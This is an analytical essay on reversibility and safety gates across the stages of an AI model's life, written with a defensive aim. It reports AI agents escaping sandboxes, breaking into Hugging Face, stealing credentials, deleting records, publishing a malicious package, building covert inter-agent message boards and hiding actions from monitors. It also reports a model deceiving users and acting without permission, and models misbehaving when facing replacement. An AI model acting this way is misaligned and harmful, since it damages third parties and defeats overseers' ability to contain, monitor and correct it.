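# Reversibility and the Placement of AI Safety Gates

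## What does it mean to undo a step in an AI model's life?

Reversibility, in AI safety, is the degree to which a developer can take back a step it has taken with a model. A company that trains a large AI model usually uses it internally first, then sells access to it, and sometimes publishes it for anyone to download. Before any of these steps, the company or a regulator can demand evidence that going ahead is safe enough. Gathering evidence takes money and time, so somebody has to decide which steps should require the most. One possible rule is to require the most evidence for the steps that are hardest to take back. Whether that rule holds up depends on what "take back" means.

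### Four steps, and who holds the model at each

A trained model is a large file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so at each step it matters who holds the weights and who can use the model.

During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to fit data or, in reinforcement learning, to raise a score for how well the model did a task. The weights are on machines that the developer owns or rents, and only the people and programs running the training interact with the model.

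Internal deployment is the use of a model, including testing, by the developer's own staff and automated systems before any outside release or without one. The developer still holds the weights, but the model now has access to much more. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists powers that a developer may give a model in-house but never grant to a customer, such as read access to private code and the ability to launch training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. A developer may also keep a model in-house permanently.

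Definitions of internal deployment differ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counts tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) as research, and says internal deployment starts when employees use the model for practical work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. A broad definition is safer when considering what can be undone, because a model can act on the outside world before anyone has put it to practical use. In September 2026, a model still in training at OpenAI got onto the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

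In hosted deployment, outsiders use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on machines the provider controls. Everything a customer does passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can monitor use, cap it, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls among others. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider can also block a given user at any time.

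In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call a model open-weight if the public can download its weights, whether or not the training data and code are also released. Not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision, which cost about $200,000 before servers. But people can rent such machines, and some small models run on a personal computer. Other companies can also load the published weights onto their own servers and sell access, so the same model may be hosted by firms its developer has never dealt with.

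A developer can skip steps or stop at any of them, but it cannot undo the last one. Once it publishes the weights of a hosted model, it cannot close the model again.

### Gates, safety cases and the burden of proof

A gate is a point in a model's life that the developer may pass only after someone has accepted the evidence required there. OpenAI describes a simple version, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and again before it is released outside the company. Gates can also depend on a model's capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company would not deploy a model that reached a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reached a "Critical" threshold also needed safeguards during development, even if the company did not plan to release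 it.

A gate can be placed partway through a step as well as before it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A gate also needs someone who can refuse. Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review the documentation and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

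The documentation OpenAI has in mind is meant to grow into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries with dangerous machinery adopted it later. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components: an argument, the evidence supporting it, an objective (the system is safe enough, as opposed to "we ran the standard tests") and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds).

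Scope is the component that ties safety cases to reversibility. Suppose a developer argues that its hosted model is safe because the developer watches every conversation and can cut off anyone who misuses the model. That argument may hold for the hosted model, but it fails if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody is watching the downloaded copies. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: inability (the model could not do the damage), control (measures around it would prevent the damage), trustworthiness and deference. Control arguments depend most on the developer still running the machines. Tse and colleagues found the same dependence when they adapted an existing risk framework to open weights, because many of its protocols assumed that the developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

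Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI researchers use safety cases. Safety engineers start writing a safety case when development begins and revise it until the system is decommissioned, whereas most AI safety cases focus on the moment of deployment and rest, roughly, on tests having found nothing bad. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its designers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash would be a poor substitute. If they are right, a safety case should include a plan for withdrawing the model from the beginning. No AI developer seems to work this way yet, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star".

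The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer carries it, the model stays where it is until the developer has made its case. If it falls on the critics, they have to show a danger to stop the model from moving on, and they would have to do so without the test results, training records or weights. Safety cases put the burden on the developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which the developer has to demonstrate that its product stays under maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator.

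A lax gate and a strict one can both put the burden of proof on the developer and differ only in how strong the evidence must be and who judges it. OpenAI moved toward outside judgment in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine its models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the chief executive's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

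### Three things "reversible" can mean

Say an office manager shares the salary spreadsheet with the whole staff by mistake and disables the link twenty minutes later. That stops anyone else from opening it, but three colleagues have already downloaded it, a dozen others remember what the person at the next desk earns, and one of them resigns over it the following week.

Disabling the link ended access, but it didn't remove the copies people had downloaded or what they remembered, and it didn't repair the harm, which was the loss of a colleague and bad feeling in the office. People use "reversible" to mean that access can be ended, that copies and knowledge can be removed, or that harm can be repaired. A developer that announces it has "withdrawn" a model is usually telling you only that it has ended access.

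OpenAI had an episode similar to the spreadsheet one in 2026. Its report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a model under limited internal use a public benchmark task, which was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six successive world-record entries credited the method, including one produced by a different company's AI model. OpenAI also paused internal access to its own model and restored it some weeks later with new safeguards. These steps succeeded in controlling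 access, but the method is still public. It was a harmless way to speed up training, but a working recipe for a cyberattack would presumably have spread just as easily.

Knowledge can also pass from one model to another. A developer may use a model to generate training data for its successor or to grade the successor's answers, and shutting down the first model does not remove what the successor learned from it. IT之家 reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, a developer should be able to find every downstream use of a misaligned model so that it can remove the effects if necessary.

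None of the three is all-or-nothing. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, legal, financial or political. The definition is sensible, although the preprint is speculative and its larger theory is hard to test. A company can refund a wrong charge with some paperwork. It can restore a deleted database from a backup, but without one, recovery is enormously expensive or impossible.

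Residual harm is harm that remains or continues after access controls have ended access to the model. The resignation is an example of harm that remains, and a downloaded salary list still going round the office is an example of harm that continues.

### Recovery time

How much residual harm builds up depends partly on speed. Recovery time is the time to detect a fault, plus the time to decide to act, plus the time to carry the action out:

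recovery time = time to detect + time to decide + time to act

OpenAI has published its own figures for each part, all for research and training. In August 2026, it announced stronger monitoring and containment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and set itself two targets, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) summarises. An alert should go out within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Once a stop order is given, a system called Control Room can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

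If each step takes as long as its target allows, the total is just over an hour. Pressing the button takes about one percent of that time, and the rest is spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The total can understate how long the fault lasts, because the first clock starts when a concern surfaces, which can be well after the fault began.

Real cases can go faster. When the model in training reached the internet that September through an error in the network's address system, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. That pause doesn't count as recovery time, but a company that expects to lose so many days of work may take longer to decide to stop.

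Whether an hour is a fast recovery time depends on what the model is doing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models acting on their own over many steps, escaped a sandbox and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform where many developers publish their models. When OpenAI afterward replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. With that much warning, an hour would have been ample time to recover. The company already knew about the incident when it ran this test, so the result somewhat overstates how well the monitoring works. For the GitHub post, an hour would probably have been too long, since the post needed only a few readers to have its effect.

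### What undoing looks like at each step

Each step has its own undo action. A developer can delete the weights that training produced, revoke internal access, or roll back a hosted model, usually by returning users to an earlier version. Undoing the publication of weights would require a recall, which means retrieving or disabling copies that other people already hold.

| Step | Undo action | Who must cooperate for it to work |
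|---|---|---|
| Training | Delete the weights | The developer's own staff, wherever a copy or backup sits |
| Internal deployment | Revoke access | The same staff, plus the teams whose tools and automated systems call the model |
| Hosted deployment | Roll back to an earlier version | The provider, and any partner company that serves the model |
| Open-weight release | Recall the copies | The download platforms, and everyone who has kept a copy |

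The developer depends more and more on people it does not employ as you move down the right-hand column, and in the last row those people are strangers.

That raises the question of whether a gate should be stricter when the step after it is harder to undo. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes this view of open weights, arguing that because release is irreversible, everything the developer does beforehand matters more. Economists make a related argument that keeping the ability to choose differently after learning more has value.

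A developer that can withdraw a hosted model within an hour may argue that it has less to prove before launch than one that cannot. This does not follow from the claim that irreversible releases need stronger evidence, because a person can want very strong evidence before an open-weight release without accepting weak evidence before a hosted one. The case for leniency also requires that the harm develop slowly enough for a rollback to catch it, and that ending access will stop it.

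## Does deleting the weights undo training?

Training looks like the easiest of the four steps to undo, because no customer relies on the model yet, the developer holds the weights, and deleting a file takes seconds. If gates should be stricter where a step is harder to undo, the gate before training could be the lightest. This holds only if deletion removes the model completely and the model did nothing with lasting effects before it was deleted.

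### What the developer has to delete

A training run saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals, so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out weeks of work. A developer that deletes the final weights but keeps the last few checkpoints usually still has a model almost as capable as the finished one.

Developers have a good reason to keep checkpoints. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that once further training has changed a model's weights, no general method brings the earlier model back without a saved copy or retraining. The preprint measures recovery like this:

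recoverability = 1 − D(original, recovered) / D(original, altered)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, applied here to the models' outputs. A score of 1 means the original behaviour is fully back, and 0 means the attempt achieved nothing. Restoring an exact saved copy scores 1 by definition. In Konduru's experiments, models with directly altered weights still differed from the original after a reset, whereas models with a removable add-on matched it once the add-on was removed. The main result is close to common sense, since you can't restore a file you didn't save. But saved copies complicate deletion, because to undo the whole training run, a developer must find and destroy the same snapshots that let it undo a bad week of training.

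A developer may also want to keep part of the model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without permission. The company hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Pretraining is also the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra therefore meant giving up only the later, cheaper part of the work. That may well have been enough if the faults came from that part, but it was much less than deleting the whole model.

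Deletion can also miss backups and copies on other companies' machines. Storage systems often make backups automatically, testing teams copy the model to wherever they work, and AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud providers. A developer can encrypt every stored copy and keep the keys elsewhere. Destroying the keys then makes all those copies unreadable at once, including forgotten ones. But any unencrypted copy stays readable, and a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them.

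Models trained on the deleted model's outputs are even harder to deal with. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. The smaller model need not contain any of the larger one's weights, so a search for copies of the weights would miss it. OpenAI's guideline on tracing a misaligned model's downstream uses would help a developer find such models, but the developer might then have to retrain all of them. The Indian Express reports that another of OpenAI's guidelines is for developers to keep transcripts of their agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter, such as write-once accounts. Investigators need those records, but a large enough collection of a model's transcripts could also be used to train an imitation of it.

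### What an outsider can verify

Nobody can confirm that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Anyone can check that a hosted model no longer answers, and an inspector with access to the developer's storage and logs can check that particular files are gone, but a copy may still exist elsewhere. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B, the large Meta model mentioned earlier, would fit on one external hard disk, since its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

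| What has to go | What an inspector could check | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Storage listings and access logs | A copy in an account or on a disk that nobody listed |
| Checkpoints | The run's record of when it saved them | Snapshots that an engineer saved by hand |
| Backups and cloud copies | Backup schedules and the provider's written confirmation | Old backups outside the normal schedule |
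| Models trained on the outputs | Records of where training data came from | Models that outsiders trained on outputs they had collected |

Even invited inspectors may have to take a company's word. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Checking a patch is easier than checking that weights have been deleted, since an evaluator can try the exploit again.

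Regulators have dealt with the problem of confirming deletion by making companies swear to it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo app company Everalbum of misleading customers about its use of face recognition and about deleting their photos. Its 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the face data it had derived without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury.

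In 2022, the FTC reached a settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. In a 2023 order over face recognition in its shops, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. The order went further than the WW settlement by also requiring Rite Aid to instruct third parties to do the same.

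These orders are a precedent for forcing a company to destroy a model, but they had a different purpose from a safety order. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should never have had. If WW had overlooked a backup on an old server, it would still have lost the use of the algorithm, so the order would mostly have worked. If a model can help someone build a weapon, an overlooked backup is still dangerous, and a sworn statement from an honest executive who doesn't know about it gives little assurance.

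### What is left to build it again

After deletion, the developer still has the training code, the dataset, the notes on which experiments failed and the engineers who ran them. The FTC orders partly addressed this by requiring companies to delete data as well as models. An AI developer that deletes a model voluntarily would normally keep everything else, and could train an equivalent model for the cost of the computing time.

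A developer may regain a deleted model's abilities without trying to recreate it. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, the next model is likely to have the deleted one's abilities. Deletion also doesn't remove any copies of the weights that were stolen beforehand.

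### Deletion is irreversible too

A developer that deletes every copy of a model can't undo the deletion. Retraining would produce a similar model, but almost certainly not the same one, and researchers who later wanted to know why the original misbehaved could no longer examine it.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some users value particular old models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so a gentler retirement might make such behaviour less likely. The fourth, which Anthropic called the most speculative,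 is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The company also promised to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and describes it in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* as the first model to go through the full process.

The pledge is cheap to keep because storing a model costs far less than serving it. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. The pledge doesn't cover models that the company abandons during training, before anyone uses them much.

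Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve model weights. If a deployed model turned out months later to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, he argues, keeping its weights would be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. He finds this scenario plausible because developers keep discovering new abilities in models months after release, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. He also rejects the argument about shutdown. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its own model, it should never have deployed that model.

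His objection is strong against an unconditional promise but weaker against preservation in general. A reader commented on the essay that the developer could move the dangerous weights to an offline, high-security facility, let researchers study them there and set a date for permanent deletion. That seems the better default for most models. Like deletion, secure storage ends everyday access, but the developer can still delete the weights later. The weights could still be stolen, however, and for a sufficiently dangerous model that risk could outweigh anything researchers might learn. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* likewise describes the pledge as a welcome precedent but expresses doubt that it does much good directly.

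OpenAI's guidelines would often make immediate deletion impractical, because researchers need the model to investigate a serious incident. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that they are supposed to look for the root cause with experiments that include resampling, which means running the model again to see how often it repeats the behaviour.

### A model can act before anyone releases it

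Deleting a model's weights does not undo what the model did while it was running. This hardly matters for pretraining, because the model only predicts text and takes no actions. It matters more for reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train agents that write code, run programs and search for information over many steps, because the model acts while it learns.

The model that got onto the live internet on September 20, 2026 was doing an exercise of this kind. OpenAI had asked it to find information about the author of a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that when the searches failed, the agent tested its network restrictions, found a gap and got an answer from a public chatbot run by someone else. It then sent the chatbot 18 more questions. Fourteen contained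 clues from the exercise, and in the other four it asked for ways to get wider internet access.

Nobody seems to have come to harm. But even if OpenAI deleted every copy of that model, the questions would still have gone to another company's service. The incident also undermined the idea that more training would have fixed the problem, since OpenAI said its reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly.

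Stopping the run took much longer than noticing the problem. The run did not stop automatically, though OpenAI had expected it to, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August target had allowed half an hour for that decision. A developer can stop its own training run without anyone else's permission, so this was close to the easiest case for a shutdown.

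The 11-day pause that followed also covered any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. The company added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found more flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on October 1 with internet access barred, although OpenAI did not announce this until October 23. The company said it would never resume training the model involved, but did not say it would delete the model.

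The September case was mild. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't on board. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that figure doesn't separate training from other uses, so we can't tell from it how often training is to blame.

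### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI already had a safety case for the September run. By its own account, the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Writing the assumptions down at least made it obvious which one had failed, and OpenAI stopped the run for that reason.

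The guidelines that OpenAI published eight days later would make it harder to get such arguments approved. They cover three layers: training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. Wallstreetcn reports that a colleague from outside the team that wrote the safety case would look for holes in it, estimate the risk separately and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. If someone later found a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company would activate a plan for pausing every affected run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

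Unlike later gates, a gate before training can't rely on tests of the model, because the model doesn't exist yet. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI dealt with this in August 2026 by keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Smaller runs are a reasonable guide as long as the larger model doesn't behave in new ways. A developer can't be sure of that, so it is sensible to repeat the review during the run, as the guidelines require.

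thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His most useful suggestion is to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when the safeguards block it. On September 20, the safeguards blocked the agent's first, direct attempt to contact the chatbot. Had that attempt been enough to stop the run, the 18 questions would never have gone out.

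### How light can the gate be?

A light gate still makes sense for small models that could do little damage even if they escaped. It also makes some sense for pretraining, where the model can't act and the developer can stop at any time. The main danger there is theft of the weights, which calls for good security more than a long argument about the model's behaviour. Anthropic seems to take a similar view, although it postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve alignment as well as security. UA.News reports that it now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder.

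The case for a light gate mostly fails for reinforcement learning on the most capable models. At this stage the developer knows least about how the model will behave, and deleting the weights afterwards would not undo a break-in to somebody's computer. OpenAI says that it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed why sandboxing alone is not enough.

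Both companies have since proposed rules that would make training gates depend on what a model can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run. OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

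Reversibility is still a good reason to demand less before a training run than before an open-weight release, because a developer can halt a run without asking customers, partners or strangers to cooperate. But the developer should have to show that it can stop the run in time, preferably by rehearsing a halt.

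## What remains after a developer revokes internal access?

Halting a training run means stopping one large job, but a model in internal use may be running in many places across the company, each with its own access to other systems. The developer owns almost everything involved, so it should be able to end that access quickly, but undoing what the model did with it is much harder.

### How revocation works

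To revoke internal access, the developer closes the accounts through which people and programs call the model, withdraws the credentials (passwords, keys and digital tokens) its agents hold, stops the agents already running and cuts their network connections. All four steps are needed. Closing accounts won't stop an agent that is already running, because it doesn't need anyone to log in again, and stopping the agent doesn't cancel credentials it has saved somewhere else. Some of the tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained around the time of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 were valid for a year.

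According to OpenAI's technical report on that intrusion, in the first hours of July 20 responders shut down six computing environments that agents had created, disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used as a message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up. The same day, they blocked the cybersecurity test behind the incident from running and cut outbound network access for the research environment it had run in.

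A developer can revoke internal access quickly once someone orders it, because doing so doesn't require a customer's consent or a software update at another company. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Anthropic was about as quick that month. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old test transcripts on July 23, found signs that Claude models had reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

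Completing a shutdown can take much longer than starting one. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the main model's family by July 23. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more little-used checkpoint. OpenAI took hours to begin stopping the test it was worried about, but ten days to find the last copy in use. It has since started building tools that can halt evaluations across the organisation.

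Revocation also fails if the developer restores access before understanding what went wrong. OpenAI had already revoked agents' credentials on July 5, after agents took over an internal service and overloaded it. Engineers rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, and shortly after midnight on July 8, agents were on the public internet.

### What revocation does not reach

After a developer revokes a model's internal access, the code the model wrote keeps running. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, as cited in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Engineers can reverse a single bad change in minutes, because version control software records every edit. But by the time they distrust the model, other people's work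 may depend on thousands of its changes, and the engineers would have to inspect the code rather than simply remove it. Reviewing changes before merging them makes that task more manageable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company runs automated reviews of infrastructure code changes before merging them.

Revoking access doesn't return stolen data. Agents in the July intrusion downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and put some of the private data they had taken into public repositories. OpenAI can delete the copies on its own machines, but it can't know whether a stranger copied the data from a public site. Stolen credentials are easier to handle because their owner can replace them, and Hugging Face had replaced two before OpenAI contacted it.

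Revoking access to a model doesn't restore data the model has deleted. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. In July, Anthropic described stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. It added in a later assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Even if Anthropic stopped using Opus 4.7 altogether, the attacked company would need a backup to get those records back.

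In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry most programmers use to install Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, without Anthropic's involvement. That would be a quick recovery from most software faults, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run the package. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems.

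Research done with the model also remains after access ends. According to OpenAI, the long-horizon model whose training method ended up on GitHub had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The disproof remains valid even though the company later paused the model.

A model can also keep habits it learned while it had unauthorised access. OpenAI trained the main model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion during weeks when agents could use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet. OpenAI shut down the service that allowed both on July 5, and on July 8 agents running on that model found a new way to leave each other messages. This doesn't prove that the training caused the behaviour, but when OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training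 went on.

### How long the 2026 cases took

The table compares cases from 2026 in which a model did something unauthorised while its developer was using or testing it. A dash marks missing information.

| Case | Event | Detected by the developer | Access ended | Disclosed | What persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | — | — | Paused, date missing; later restored with monitoring | July 20 | A published training method that others built on |
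| Access to Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | August | — | September 10, to the Australian government | — |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 19 for the first test runs, July 29 for the last checkpoint | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Copies of private code and data |
| Three breached organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July 23–24 | The runs had ended; Anthropic stopped new ones on July 23 | July 30 | Stolen data and credentials, deleted records, a package that had run on 15 systems |
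| A fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August | The run had ended | September | — |

The Hugging Face case has the best-documented timeline. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on July 11. OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours later, and staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after that. Detection therefore took about 97 percent of the time between the first extraction and the first stop. The response took longer than detection if it is counted until July 29, when OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint, but the evaluation runs were the urgent part to stop.

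During the five-and-a-half-hour delay, agents read 956 entries from the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys, took control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account. The delay didn't affect Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended six days earlier, but it gave the agents time to seriously damage OpenAI's own security.

Revocation did not end the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that the attack wound down after many of their runs terminated on July 12. The investigators don't know why so many runs stopped at once. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope of METR's work, so the detection times come from OpenAI alone.

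Anthropic's cases had longer delays. It began its review at least twelve weeks after the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, went unnoticed from January until August. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was nothing left to revoke by the time anyone looked. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took six to eleven weeks to learn what had happened, and the Australian government heard twelve weeks after the event. The long-horizon case is inconclusive because OpenAI's post omits when the model broke the rules, when staff noticed and when they paused it. OpenAI reported only that access had been back for several weeks by July 20.

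Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents mainly because it wasn't looking for them. Once staff started, they took only two days to go through 141,006 test runs and identify three incidents. Before that, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It started the full review because of OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, and the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism is harsh but fair for the period before July. The two-day search missed the January incident, and Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It found no other cases as serious.

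Part of OpenAI's problem was judgement. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Even after Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI's first response, a day later, was to ask as a customer whether its own data was safe.

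If the June alert counted as the moment of detection, 22 days would move from "time to detect" to "time to decide". Under either count, most of the delay came before anyone ordered a stop. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, because a different set of runs carried it out, but a proper investigation might have. A prompt alert doesn't guarantee a prompt decision, as the September training run showed.

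Letting the monitoring system act without waiting for a person is therefore more useful than a faster off switch, which would have made little difference in most of these cases. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, to detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If it works, it cuts recovery time almost to nothing for the faults it recognises.

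### Does internal deployment need its own gate?

Developers can revoke internal access quickly, but in 2026 they repeatedly did so after the damage had occurred. That weakens the argument for a light gate before internal deployment.

A gate before public release doesn't cover models that a company keeps for internal use. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so such a gate wouldn't have covered it. Anthropic has also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

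Models in internal use also often have fewer safeguards than the ones customers get. In cybersecurity tests, developers have a good reason to leave filters off, because blocked tasks would keep them from measuring what a model can do. But the model is then at its most dangerous when containment is the only protection. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

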